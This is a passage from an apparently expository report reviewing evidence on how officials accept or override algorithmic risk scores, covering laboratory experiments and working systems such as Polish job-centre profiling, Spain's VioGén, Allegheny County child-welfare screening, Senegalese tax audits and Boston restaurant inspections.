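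A gap of four percentage points is small, and participants may have failed through no fault of their own. They had the same nine facts about each pupil as the model, so a brilliant pupil with an ordinary profile looked like any other. An official who reads only the fields that produced the flag is in the same position, but one who telephones the landlord can learn something the model did not know. Participants in the experiment had no way to seek more information.

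The same experiment provides only slight evidence that people defer more to computers than to other people. Participants were equally likely to change advice from the model and from the person. When they changed it, the average adjustment was around ten percentiles, and they moved the model's recommendation by about 0.9 percentiles less than the person's. Sele and Chugunova interpret this as automation bias, but an effect of that size would rarely change a decision from payment to refusal.

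The 63% figure is also hard to reconcile with the view that people accept a pre-filled answer out of inertia alone. Changing a number took a few keystrokes, nobody would blame a participant for a bad change, and accurate predictions paid more. In the earlier model of the official's incentives, this means the extra work (k) and the blame (B) were both close to zero, and the model predicts frequent overrides when they are.

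Being able to adjust the model's answers also made participants more comfortable with it. When they could choose their source of advice, they chose the model 66% of the time if its answer would be final, and seven percentage points more often if they could adjust it. Participants who could adjust the model's answers also reported more confidence in their own (48 out of 100, against 41), although those answers were less accurate. This fits Green's concern that human oversight can reassure people about a tool without making it safer.

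### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Selective adherence is the narrower claim that people follow advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believe. In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This bias was about as strong with algorithmic advice as with human advice.

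The result did not replicate among the civil servants. Their sample was larger, so chance is less likely to have hidden an effect of the same size. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants may have been unusually alert to ethnic bias because the third experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In that scandal, the tax authority had relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Professional training could also explain the difference, or the earlier finding could have been due to chance. A single experiment run so soon after the scandal can't separate these explanations.

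The European experiment supports selective adherence less strongly than its conclusion implies. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals followed the generic model more often when its preferences matched their own. But they also found that professionals' own preferences influenced their choices by the same amount with either model as with no advice. For example, if one banker chooses the man in 55% of pairs and another does so in 45%, advice in favour of men that adds five points to each raises the rates to 60% and 50%. The first banker agrees with the advice more often, but it moved both bankers equally, whereas selective adherence would require it to move the first banker further.

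Evidence that people use scores unevenly is older and comes mainly from American criminal justice. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports an experiment with participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read descriptions of defendants and predicted who would miss a court date or be arrested before trial, and they earned more for accurate predictions. Some also saw a computer's risk score. The scores led participants to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones. Participants who saw the scores still predicted less accurately than the computer alone, and they could not judge how accurate their own predictions or the computer's had been.

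In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen tested several ways of presenting the score, for both pretrial release and lending. Some improved participants' predictions, but bias in how participants used the score remained under all of them. Neither experiment measured participants' prior beliefs about race, so the results are consistent with selective adherence but don't demonstrate it.

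Something similar can happen outside the laboratory. Albright, whose work Lee and colleagues summarise, examined a reform in Kentucky that gave judges a recommended bail outcome based on a risk score. Judges overrode the recommendation and set harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. The comparison was not randomised, but it involved real judges and defendants.

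A score can also change what people think a decision is for. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) asked 2,140 lay participants to decide whether to release defendants and whether to approve government loans. In the bail task, the score made participants more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, it made them more cautious overall, and they gave out 8.3% less aid. These shifts offset the benefit of more accurate predictions.

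This may matter more than automation bias in a benefit office. An official could judge the risk of fraud accurately and still refuse too many people, because seeing a score at the top of the file made her overlook the claimant's need for money. In the incentive model, the score would then affect how much weight she gives to a wrongful payment as well as how likely she thinks the flag is to be wrong.

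### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from who took part. Earlier experiments cited by both Lee and colleagues and Sele and Chugunova found that lay people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. Sele and Chugunova suggest that experts would have relied on the recommendations in their experiment less than the students did. The results for the admissions officers and the European professionals fit this explanation. But expertise cannot explain all of the disagreement, because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no special deference to algorithms in any of their samples.

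Lay participants also usually make predictions, while experts make decisions, as *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) points out. A student who guesses a test result doesn't have to consider what happens to the pupil. Such experiments can still reveal general habits in how people combine their own judgment with a computer's, and the paper defends them on that ground.

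When people see the advice may also matter. Sele and Chugunova's participants started from an answer on the screen, and most other experiments show the advice alongside the case. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes a more extreme arrangement in RisCanvi, a Catalan tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Staff receive the tool's assessment and press one button to validate it or another to modify it, without ever recording their own judgment. The paper argues that the assessment then acts as an anchor, and its two experiments test whether showing the advice at a different time helps.

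Feedback can make people trust an algorithm less. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people lost faith in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still did better than the human alternative. Sele and Chugunova gave no feedback, because in practice people often don't learn quickly whether a prediction was right, and their participants preferred the algorithm. Fraud officials tend to hear more about their wrongful payments than their wrongful refusals, so they could lose confidence in their own judgment and keep trusting the score.

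De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, report that complex tasks and time pressure may increase reliance on a computer's advice. In their own study, staff who screened calls about child welfare were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. These staff could draw on information the score left out, whereas Sele and Chugunova's students saw only the facts the model had used.

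### The expectation to accept

The experiments leave out much of what makes acceptance the easier choice in an office. Departing from the advice cost participants very little.

| Experiments | Who took part | What the researchers varied | Cost of departing from the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Admissions officers | Which of two scores appeared | No formal cost, and the score recommended no outcome |
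| Gaudeul and colleagues | HR and banking professionals | No advice, fair advice or discriminatory advice | Often some lost earnings |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Dutch participants, then civil servants | Source of the advice and, later, the teacher's background | None, since the choice was hypothetical |
| Sele and Chugunova | Mostly students | Source of the advice and whether participants could change it | A few keystrokes, and pay if the change was wrong |
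| Green and Chen | Online workers | Whether a score appeared, and how | Pay, if the prediction was worse |

Participants in the laboratory studies had no backlog and no supervisor who would ask why they had paid a flagged claim. The admissions officers had a heavy workload and an employer, but the experiment did not vary either one. Writing about research on judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly point out that experiments simplify the information a real judge has to deal with.

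No published experiment appears to vary whether managers expect officials to accept the score. Such an experiment would give all officials the same cases and scores, tell a randomly chosen group that managers expected them to accept the score, and leave the others free to decide. The closest work is by Jolly and colleagues (2026), whom Lee and colleagues cite for the finding that people may defer to an algorithm that restricts their autonomy. Jolly and colleagues linked such algorithms to unethical behaviour and to workers shifting responsibility away from themselves. But an algorithm that limits what workers can do differs from a manager who disapproves when they use discretion they formally have.

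The follow-up to the European experiment suggests that the expectation would matter. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Interviews with 13 volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are, and people may not act as they say they do. Still, professionals who mostly disregarded the computer when nobody objected might well have followed it if their employer had told them to.

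Officials in real offices may not always accept scores more often than people in laboratory experiments do. Extra work and blame for overrides push officials towards the score, but officials may also have years of experience and can ask a claimant for documents. Accountability can increase or reduce acceptance. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people answerable to others reduced automation bias. An official who has to answer for wrongful refusals as well as wrongful payments has a reason to read the file closely.

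## How often staff depart from scores in working systems

Unlike experiments, records from working offices reflect the effects of backlogs, supervisors and blame. The override rates in these records vary widely. Clerks in Polish job centres changed fewer than 1 in 100 of the computer's results, while a child protection office in Pennsylvania overrode about a third of the flags that were supposed to be mandatory. None of the systems in this section scores fraud. The Polish system sorted unemployed people by the help they could get, and a Spanish one rates the danger to women who report violent partners. The others are two American tools that predict whether a child will enter foster care, and RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool.

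A benefit office can't assume that its own rate would resemble any of these. The harmful errors also differ, because a claimant is hurt when an official accepts a fraud score that is too high, while the danger to a victim of violence comes from accepting a score that is too low. The reasons staff gave are more likely to apply there, because time, blame and access to information matter in any office that handles cases in bulk.

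### Under 1% in Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland introduced a scoring system in job centres in almost 350 towns and cities. According to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, the computer used 24 pieces of information to put each unemployed person into one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could apply for. About two thirds went into the middle profile, which received most of the resources. Around 30% went into a profile for people with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little.

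A clerk could accept or refuse the computer's result. In early statistics, clerks overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. They rarely did so mainly because they lacked the time to consider a result in detail, but also because they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. These reasons correspond to extra work and blame in the incentive model. Trust in the tool is a less likely explanation, since 44% of job centres told a government evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

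The official rate probably understates how often clerks influenced the result. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics from the job centres. They found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it. Clerks could do this when interviewing jobseekers, because they had to match each person's answer about the main obstacle to finding work to one of 22 options. A clerk who wanted a different profile could pick a different option, and the statistics would count the result as accepted.

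Practice also varied from place to place, which a single national rate does not show. AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer's decision was final in many areas but only one part of a broader assessment in others, and that clerks sometimes adjusted a decision to suit the unemployed person.

*How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on computers. It identifies four types of factor that shape oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish case has clear examples of most of them. The labour ministry's policy aims conflicted, because it wanted the tool to be advisory but also wanted offices to make more uniform decisions. The shortage of time was organisational, and the fixed list of answers was technological. Professional factors, such as training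 and how far clerks feel responsible for a decision, are harder to see in statistics.

The law gave unemployed people no right to challenge the profile or to demand that a person reconsider it, although many complained through administrative law. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against the system on the narrower ground that parliament, rather than the government, should have specified which data the system used. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019.

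### An old figure from Spain

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. When a woman reports him, an officer fills in a questionnaire and VioGén assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determines her protection, which ranges from an occasional discreet check to a guard at her home. An officer who disagrees may raise the level but can't lower it.

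*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reports that officers keep the risk level that the system assigns automatically in 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* gives the same figure. Both trace it to 2014, and Eticas names the source as Zurita Bayona, so the two reports do not confirm each other. One passage in the Eticas audit gives the figure as 95% of officers, which would be a different finding, because changes in 5% of cases could come from a few officers or from nearly all of them.

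The figure is 12 years old, and the tool has changed since. A revision in March 2019 added a separate calculation of the risk of homicide and nearly doubled the number of high-risk cases. The computer and officers together rated 5.8% of active cases as medium risk or above in 2015 and 12.9% in 2021. Officers may respond differently to a tool that issues more warnings. Eticas cites research from 2020 suggesting that officers relied more on the automatic level when the pandemic increased their workload.

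Because officers can only raise the level, the 95% acceptance rate includes any cases in which an officer thought the level was too high. Officers may also have had good reason to accept some of the levels. A 2017 study by VioGén's developers tested how well the system ranked cases by the risk of another assault. Its results ranged from 0.658 to 0.8, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

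The tool's value for predicting homicide was much less clear. A leaked judicial document from 2014 showed that 14 of the 15 women killed that year after reporting their attackers had been in the two lowest levels. About 94% of all active cases were in those levels in 2015, so the women who died had ratings much like everyone else's. The levels may have contained little information about homicide, or protection at the higher levels may have prevented deaths, but fifteen cases are too few to tell.

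A risk level that police leave unchanged can also influence other officials, and may later count as evidence in court. In February 2018 a woman in Castellón reported threats from her husband, and the police report rated the risk as low. A judge refused her request to stop him seeing their two daughters, partly because of that rating, and he killed both girls in September. One case can't show how often officers should have raised the level.

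### Allegheny County's faulty scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced its Family Screening Tool for staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. The tool searches public records and gives each call a score from 1 to 20. Its first version predicted whether a child would be the subject of another call or enter foster care. If the foster care score reached 18, staff saw a message that an investigation was mandatory, but a supervisor could still approve a decision not to investigate.

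*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined calls up to December 2017. Staff declined to investigate 34% of the cases labelled mandatory, which suggests they did not treat the label as an order.

A software fault also made it possible to compare how staff responded to correct and incorrect scores. Some database searches returned zeros when they should have found records, which made some scores too high or too low. Among cases labelled mandatory only because of a miscalculation, staff declined to investigate 43%. The tendency to depart from incorrect scores was stronger when the scores were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher, but about 30% of the others. Of the cases investigated in that range, more than half of those with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of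 the others.

Staff could have produced the same pattern without noticing that any score was wrong, by judging each case on the call and the original records, which still held the correct information. That would arguably be better evidence of real review than spotting a software fault, because it would mean staff had grounds for their decisions besides the score.

The fault comes close to a test of whether staff or the score decided, because such a test changes only the score and keeps the case the same. Among cases that should have been mandatory, staff investigated a similar share whatever score they saw, even when the foster care score on the screen was more than 12 points too low. Yet the tool did affect their work. Staff investigated 58% of such cases before August 2016 and 71% afterwards. One possible explanation for both findings is that the fault did not affect cases at random, so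 those with wrong scores may have had other warning signs that made up for the missing points.

The researchers discussed the results with county staff and suggested two reasons for them. Staff could still hear the call and search the records themselves, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people who had never made these decisions without a score would do as well.

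### What staff did to the racial gap

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) studied the same county up to May 2018 and found that supervisors had overridden the mandatory label for 21% of the children who received it. The earlier study found 34%, but it covered a different period, and the 2022 study used corrected scores in place of the faulty ones that staff had seen.

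Cheng and colleagues' best-known finding is that the gap between the shares of Black and white children the county investigated was 9 percentage points with staff making the decisions, compared with 20 under a hypothetical policy of investigating every case that scored 15 or more and no others. The gap was 11.3 points before the tool arrived, so staff prevented the tool from widening it. The actual fall was only about two points, and Cheng and colleagues caution that other changes in the county could explain it.

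The paper's figures also show that an overall rate can reveal little about how staff depart from scores. Staff departed from the hypothetical policy for about 35% of Black children and 37% of white children, but the departures went in different directions.

| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Policy would investigate, staff did not | 22.3% | 17.6% |
| Policy would not investigate, staff did | 13.1% | 19.5% |
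| Net effect of staff on the share investigated | −9.2 points | +1.9 points |

(The white children's figure in the second row follows from the paper's counts. Some of these departures were not overrides in the strict sense, since the tool made no clear recommendation for scores from 10 to 14.)

Whether the departures were improvements depends on what the decision was meant to achieve. Judged by later calls and foster care placements, the hypothetical policy would have been right 51.0% of the time and staff were right 46.5%. But staff told Cheng and colleagues that these were poor measures of abuse, because divorced parents report each other out of spite and some children enter foster care because of family conflict rather than mistreatment. Staff were looking for immediate danger, such as a home with no food. One caseworker wanted to decline a case with the maximum score of 20 because the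 child was already in custody and investigating the family would have achieved nothing.

These explanations come from interviews with 13 staff in July 2021, three years after the period in the data. By then, the county was using a newer version of the tool. The researchers also showed the staff figures on the racial gap before asking about fairness, which may have influenced their answers.

A fraud office could face a similar dispute over its goal. If its model predicts which claims officials will refuse, an official who pays an honest claimant with untidy paperwork may make the right decision even if it lowers the model's measured accuracy.

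### Two changed decisions in Colorado

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of possible mistreatment. The transcripts show what staff said to one another when a score appeared, which override statistics don't. The county randomly chose which teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. Those teams discussed each report and reached a view before opening the score.

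Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse because important information was missing. A score of 16 prompted a caseworker to ask the others to take the uncertainty more seriously. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues who were already looking into the family.

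Teams never questioned a score that matched their own judgement. They found scores in the middle of the range useless, and they usually explained away scores that conflicted with their judgement. They argued that the tool gave too much weight to a family's history, or that it did not account for the current allegation. The second point was correct, since the tool did not use the current report. Still, accepting scores that match a belief and dismissing those that conflict with it resembles selective adherence, except that the teams were defending a belief they had just formed by reading the file.

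Staff who ignored a high score were not necessarily wrong. Even among children with the maximum score, only 35% were expected to enter foster care within two years. A team that investigates because of an allegation of violence today is also judging something other than the chance of future foster care, which the model forecasts.

Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions, which they took as further evidence that the scores rarely changed minds. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the odds of an investigation were about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. A larger randomised trial in the county, which the paper summarises, found that staff with access to scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

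The teams knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new. In an office that had used scores for years, staff might trust them more or stop looking at them. Even in Douglas County, one team that had decided not to investigate worried that a supervisor would overrule it "because of the score".

### Overrides as a limited budget

The incentive model treats each override as a separate choice. In *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026), an official can depart from the default only a limited number of times, perhaps because managers would object to more. Since a better use for an override may come along later, her best policy is to override only when the gain is at least as large as the expected value of saving the override.

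Suppose an official has one override left and two flagged claims to decide in turn. For each claim, an override has a 50% chance of gaining nothing, a 40% chance of gaining 1, and a 10% chance of gaining 10, perhaps because the claimant faces eviction. Saving the override for the second claim is therefore worth 1.4 on average (0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 10). If overriding the first flag would gain only 1, she saves the override and accepts a flag she knows is wrong.

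If instead half of all overrides would gain nothing and the other half would gain 2.8, the average is still 1.4, but she overrides the first wrong flag she sees because waiting can't bring her a better one. Multiplying all the gains by 100 would not change her choice in either example. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of distributions, how often the official overrides depends on how unevenly the gains are spread, not on how large they are.

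A low override rate may therefore mean that officials are saving their overrides, even if they disagree with many more scores. An agency can lead staff to do this without announcing a limit. The instruction in the IPIC manual that managers should raise the alarm if staff reject "too many" cases could have this effect.

The evidence that officials behave this way is weaker. Pokharel and colleagues used records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers had no score. They trained a simple model to predict where caseworkers usually placed a household, and counted any other placement as an override. When the model predicted transitional housing, each move-out from transitional housing in the previous week lowered the odds that caseworkers would send the household to an emergency shelter instead by about 5%. This fits the theory, but caseworkers may simply have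 used rooms when they were free.

The odds of an unusual placement were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. This may be because officials with a weekly budget spend it early, but Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that households that had waited over the weekend may have had different needs.

### Why the rates differ

| System | Rule on departing from the result | How often staff departed | Reasons |
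|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Clerk may accept or refuse | Just under 1% of results | Little time, fear of supervisors |
| VioGén, Spain | Officer may raise the level but not lower it | About 5% of cases, from a 2014 source | More reliance on the tool when workload rose |
| Allegheny County | Supervisor must approve and document departures from a mandatory flag | 34% or 21% of mandatory flags, depending on the study | Score omitted the allegation and gave too much weight to past contact with services |
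| Douglas County | Score does not require any action | No overall rate, but scores changed two decisions | Score relied on history and lacked context |

The rates differ partly because they cover different sets of results. The Polish and Spanish figures cover all results, including routine ones that nobody would dispute, while Allegheny's cover only the most serious flags. In Cheng and colleagues' data, about 29% of the children had a mandatory flag, and supervisors overrode 21% of those flags. Formal overrides therefore affected only about 6% of all the children, which is close to VioGén's 5%. Staff in Allegheny also departed from lower scores, but those departures needed no formal override.

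The order of work probably matters too. Staff in both American counties assessed a case before they opened the score, so they had already formed their own view. In Poland and Spain the computer assigned a category based on a completed form, and the clerk or officer then decided whether to change it. The American staff also had more help. Teams in Douglas County spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, and at least two people in Allegheny looked at each case. Polish clerks were short of time and worried about what their supervisors would think.

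Overrides were frequent in Allegheny even though they needed a supervisor's approval, but this requirement may have been less of a burden there than it would be elsewhere. According to Cheng and colleagues, supervisors already made the final decision on every report. Overriding a mandatory flag mainly required them to write down a reason. In a benefit office where officials normally close files alone, the same rule would add a second person and a delay.

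Accepting a flag in Allegheny also had a different effect on workload, because it led to an investigation. The county investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it had no capacity for more, so staff had to turn some cases away. An official who accepts a recommendation to refuse a benefit closes the file, while overriding the recommendation may require more work. Allegheny is therefore a better guide to fraud scores that select people for investigation than to scores that recommend a refusal.

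None of this proves which difference mattered most, because the offices differ in country, profession and purpose, and nobody has varied one of these while keeping the others the same.

### What an override rate leaves out

A high override rate can be as misleading as a low one. In the earlier example, 4,900 of the 6,300 flagged claims are not fraudulent. One official tosses a coin for each claim and overrides half of the flags, paying 2,450 honest claimants and 700 fraudulent ones. Another reads every file, finds firm evidence that 3,150 claims are honest, and pays only those. Both override 50% of the flags, although the first official has not reviewed any claims.

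A low rate of departure may also hide a weak tool. RisCanvi's risk levels inform the staff evaluations that Catalan judges consider when deciding on parole. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) tested the tool on 1,881 releases from 2019. Its predictions were right 71.5% of the time, but about 71% of those released did not return to prison within five years, so rating everyone as low risk would have been right almost as often. RisCanvi missed 84% of the people who did return, and staff who accepted every prediction would have missed them too. The study does not report how often staff changed the tool's results.

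Some scores also depend on which of several similarly accurate models is used. Singh and Castillo built 78 alternatives to RisCanvi with similar accuracy, and for about 30% of people at least one gave a different result from the rest. If staff depart from a score in such a case, they may be choosing a result that another good model would have given.

An agency learns more from whether staff override wrong flags more often than right ones. The coin-tossing official overrides half of each, while the careful one overrides 64% of the wrong flags and none of the right ones. Allegheny's software fault allowed a rough version of this comparison. Staff rejected 43% of the miscalculated mandatory flags and 34% of all mandatory flags. An agency could make the comparison by auditing a random sample of accepted and rejected flags. It would have to establish the facts of each claimant's case, because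 a correctly calculated score can still flag an honest person.

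## Scores and human judgment in tax audits, permits and inspections

Tax authorities and licensing bodies mostly use scores to choose whom to examine. As in Allegheny County, accepting such a score creates work, so an official who would accept a recommendation to refuse a benefit might well ignore one to audit an unfamiliar firm. Field trials in Senegal and Boston found officials ignoring similar recommendations. The trials also compared the cases officials picked with those a formula picked.

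### Inspectors against a formula in Senegal

Before 2018, tax inspectors in Senegal chose every firm they audited, using rules of thumb such as avoiding firms with low turnover. The tax authority then let researchers select some of the firms, as *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes. Inspectors submitted their choices first. The researchers then ranked the firms in each tax office by a risk score and usually took the same number from the top. Each method supplied half of the full audits, which a team carries out at the firm's premises. For desk audits, which one inspector carries out from the office, the researchers picked a small number of firms at random, and the two methods supplied equal shares of the rest.

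The score combined ten indicators. Four compared a firm's tax returns with outside records, so a firm scored higher if it declared fewer sales than its customs records and government contracts implied. The other six compared the firm with similar firms to find, for example, unusually low profit margins. The researchers gave these six less weight because a low margin may only reflect a bad year. They decided against machine learning because the authority had few digital records of past audits, and because they wanted inspectors to understand why the formula had picked a firm.

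*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that tax inspectors chose audits better than a formula did. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the formula had selected than those they had chosen themselves, and the formula's audits detected 47% less evasion. The formula's audits were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The paper estimates that a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

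The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. An earlier version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* put the shortfall in detected evasion at 89%, while the 2022 draft, which used partial data, found no significant difference in the payments inspectors demanded. *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) reports that World Bank analysts later reran the code for the revised paper. Their check confirms the calculations, but it can't show how much of the gap the formula caused.

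Some of the difference in results between the inspectors' picks and the formula's may have come from the inspectors' effort. Their spreadsheets marked the researchers' cases as "New methods", so they could tell which cases they hadn't chosen, and the trial didn't change their pay or careers. An inspector who trusted her own choices could work harder on those cases, which would make the formula's picks look worse than they were.

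Bachas and colleagues instead point to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. Preliminary results in the 2022 draft support the point about data. Outside records covered only about 28% of taxpayers. Audits selected by the formula were more likely than those selected by inspectors to find evasion when firms had such records, and less likely when they did not. Inspectors also chose firms whose declared turnover was 53% higher on average, so the same rate of evasion brought in more money.

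For some randomly chosen desk audits, the researchers gave inspectors a spreadsheet of the firm's data or a list of its three main risk flags. In the preliminary results, inspectors were more likely to start these audits but did not find more evasion. This fits the incentive model, because the spreadsheet saved them work but may not have contained anything they could not have found themselves.

Algorithms did better at valuing property in the same country. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) found that their valuations in Dakar were more accurate and fairer than those of officials, whose errors came from limited knowledge rather than collusion. One likely reason algorithms did better at this task is that buildings are in plain view, while firms that evade tax hide the income auditors want to find.

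An algorithm can also do harm by changing who handles a case. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) ran an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency that randomly assigned analysts case lists drawn up by either managers or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases completed on time by five percentage points. Managers had been matching complex cases to experienced analysts, and the algorithm disrupted that matching. A benefit office could have the same problem if its software sent the most doubtful flags to whoever was free.

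### Whom American audits reach

In the United States, what a formula was designed to look for affected whom the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and neighbourhoods. Most of the gap came from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low-paid workers. Among those claimants, the IRS also audited Black taxpayers more often than others.

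Suppose one return has an 80% chance of overclaiming a credit by $2,000, and another has a 30% chance of hiding $20,000 in tax. The first audit is more likely to find an error, but the second would recover more on average ($6,000 against $1,600). Elzayn and colleagues found that selecting returns to recover the most unpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. Selecting them to avoid audits that find nothing, or to focus on wrongly claimed credits, tended to raise those rates.

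The IRS conducts most audits of this credit by post. It typically withholds the disputed refund and asks for documents, such as proof that a child lived with the claimant. If the claimant doesn't reply, the agency disallows the credit, much as HMRC could end Child Benefit over an unanswered letter.

In May 2023 Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, told the Senate that the agency's initial research supported the finding of a racial gap. That September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce postal audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit and several other credits, and was changing how it selected returns. With fewer audits, fewer eligible families have to prove their claims, but the racial gap could persist among the remaining audits. To check, the IRS would have to estimate taxpayers' race as the researchers did.

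### Boston's restaurant inspectors

The best field evidence that overrides can make results worse comes from restaurant inspections in Boston. Finding an imminent danger to public health can lead to a temporary suspension of a restaurant's food permit, so the choice of which restaurants to inspect affects which ones risk closure. The city aimed to inspect every restaurant twice a year but lacked the staff.

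*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) evaluated a trial that ran from 1 February to 25 March 2016. Inspectors first ranked the restaurants in their areas in the order they planned to visit them. Two algorithms ranked the same restaurants. One used their average number of past violations, and the other, a machine-learning model, also used data from the review website Yelp. The city combined the top choices from all three rankings, shuffled them, and asked inspectors to work down the list. It told inspectors that staff had used data to add some restaurants, but did not mention an algorithm.

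Inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on the lists, and they strongly favoured those they had chosen themselves. The table covers restaurants that only one method ranked in its top 20. Violations are weighted by severity, so a building defect counts as one point and a serious risk of food poisoning as five.

| Ranked in the top 20 only by | Restaurants | Share inspected | Average violation points found |
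|---|---|---|---|
| The inspector | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| The model using Yelp data | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| Past violations | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |

These averages allow a rough estimate of how many violation points inspectors missed by departing from the list. They made 228 visits to the restaurants in the table and found about 1,830 points. The same number of visits, spread across the three groups in proportion to their size as the shuffled list intended, would have yielded about 2,020, or 10% more. Visiting all 205 of the algorithms' choices first would have yielded about 2,570, or 40% more than the actual total.

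Both estimates assume that the restaurants inspectors skipped were as dirty as the ones they visited. If inspectors could tell which of the algorithms' choices were clean and skipped those, the estimates are too high. Glaeser and colleagues found no sign that inspectors had favoured restaurants near the top of the algorithms' rankings, but this doesn't show how clean the skipped restaurants were. Random visits, like the random checks that Germany's tax code requires alongside risk scores, would have helped to test the assumption.

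Other aims do not seem to explain why inspectors departed from the list. They most often said it ignored travelling distance, but many passed over one of the algorithms' choices that was closer than the restaurant they visited next. Their choices also did not do significantly better at reaching overdue restaurants or finding more serious violations. Inspectors seem to have relied on rules of thumb, such as that older restaurants and chains were more likely to break the rules. The restaurants that only inspectors ranked highly were 7.3 years old on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the two algorithms' choices.

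Fairness is a better argument for some of the inspectors' departures from the rankings. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reports that both algorithms were more likely than inspectors to target restaurants serving "ethnic cuisine". A city might reasonably accept finding fewer violations in exchange for spreading inspections more evenly, although the study does not show that inspectors skipped restaurants for this reason. Past violations can also reflect how strict earlier inspectors were, so a ranking based on them could send inspectors back to restaurants that had simply had a stricter inspector.

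*Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023), the published version, is slightly more favorable to the inspectors. It concludes that they departed from the recommendations partly to serve other aims, but without improving outcomes overall. Boston tried targeted inspections for a few more years and then returned to its old system. In another city whose managers the researchers interviewed, 39% of 36 inspectors never used the available recommendations.

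Research on American bail decisions suggests that some officials override algorithms well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but 10% did better on both accuracy and fairness. The better judges were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events. An agency that removed all discretion because overrides did worse on average would lose the good overrides its best staff make.

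Inspectors in both Boston and Senegal disregarded the advice from scores and preferred cases they had chosen themselves. The advice seems to have been better than the inspectors' own judgment in Boston and worse in Senegal, so their preference is weak evidence of how good a score is.

### Permission to enter a country

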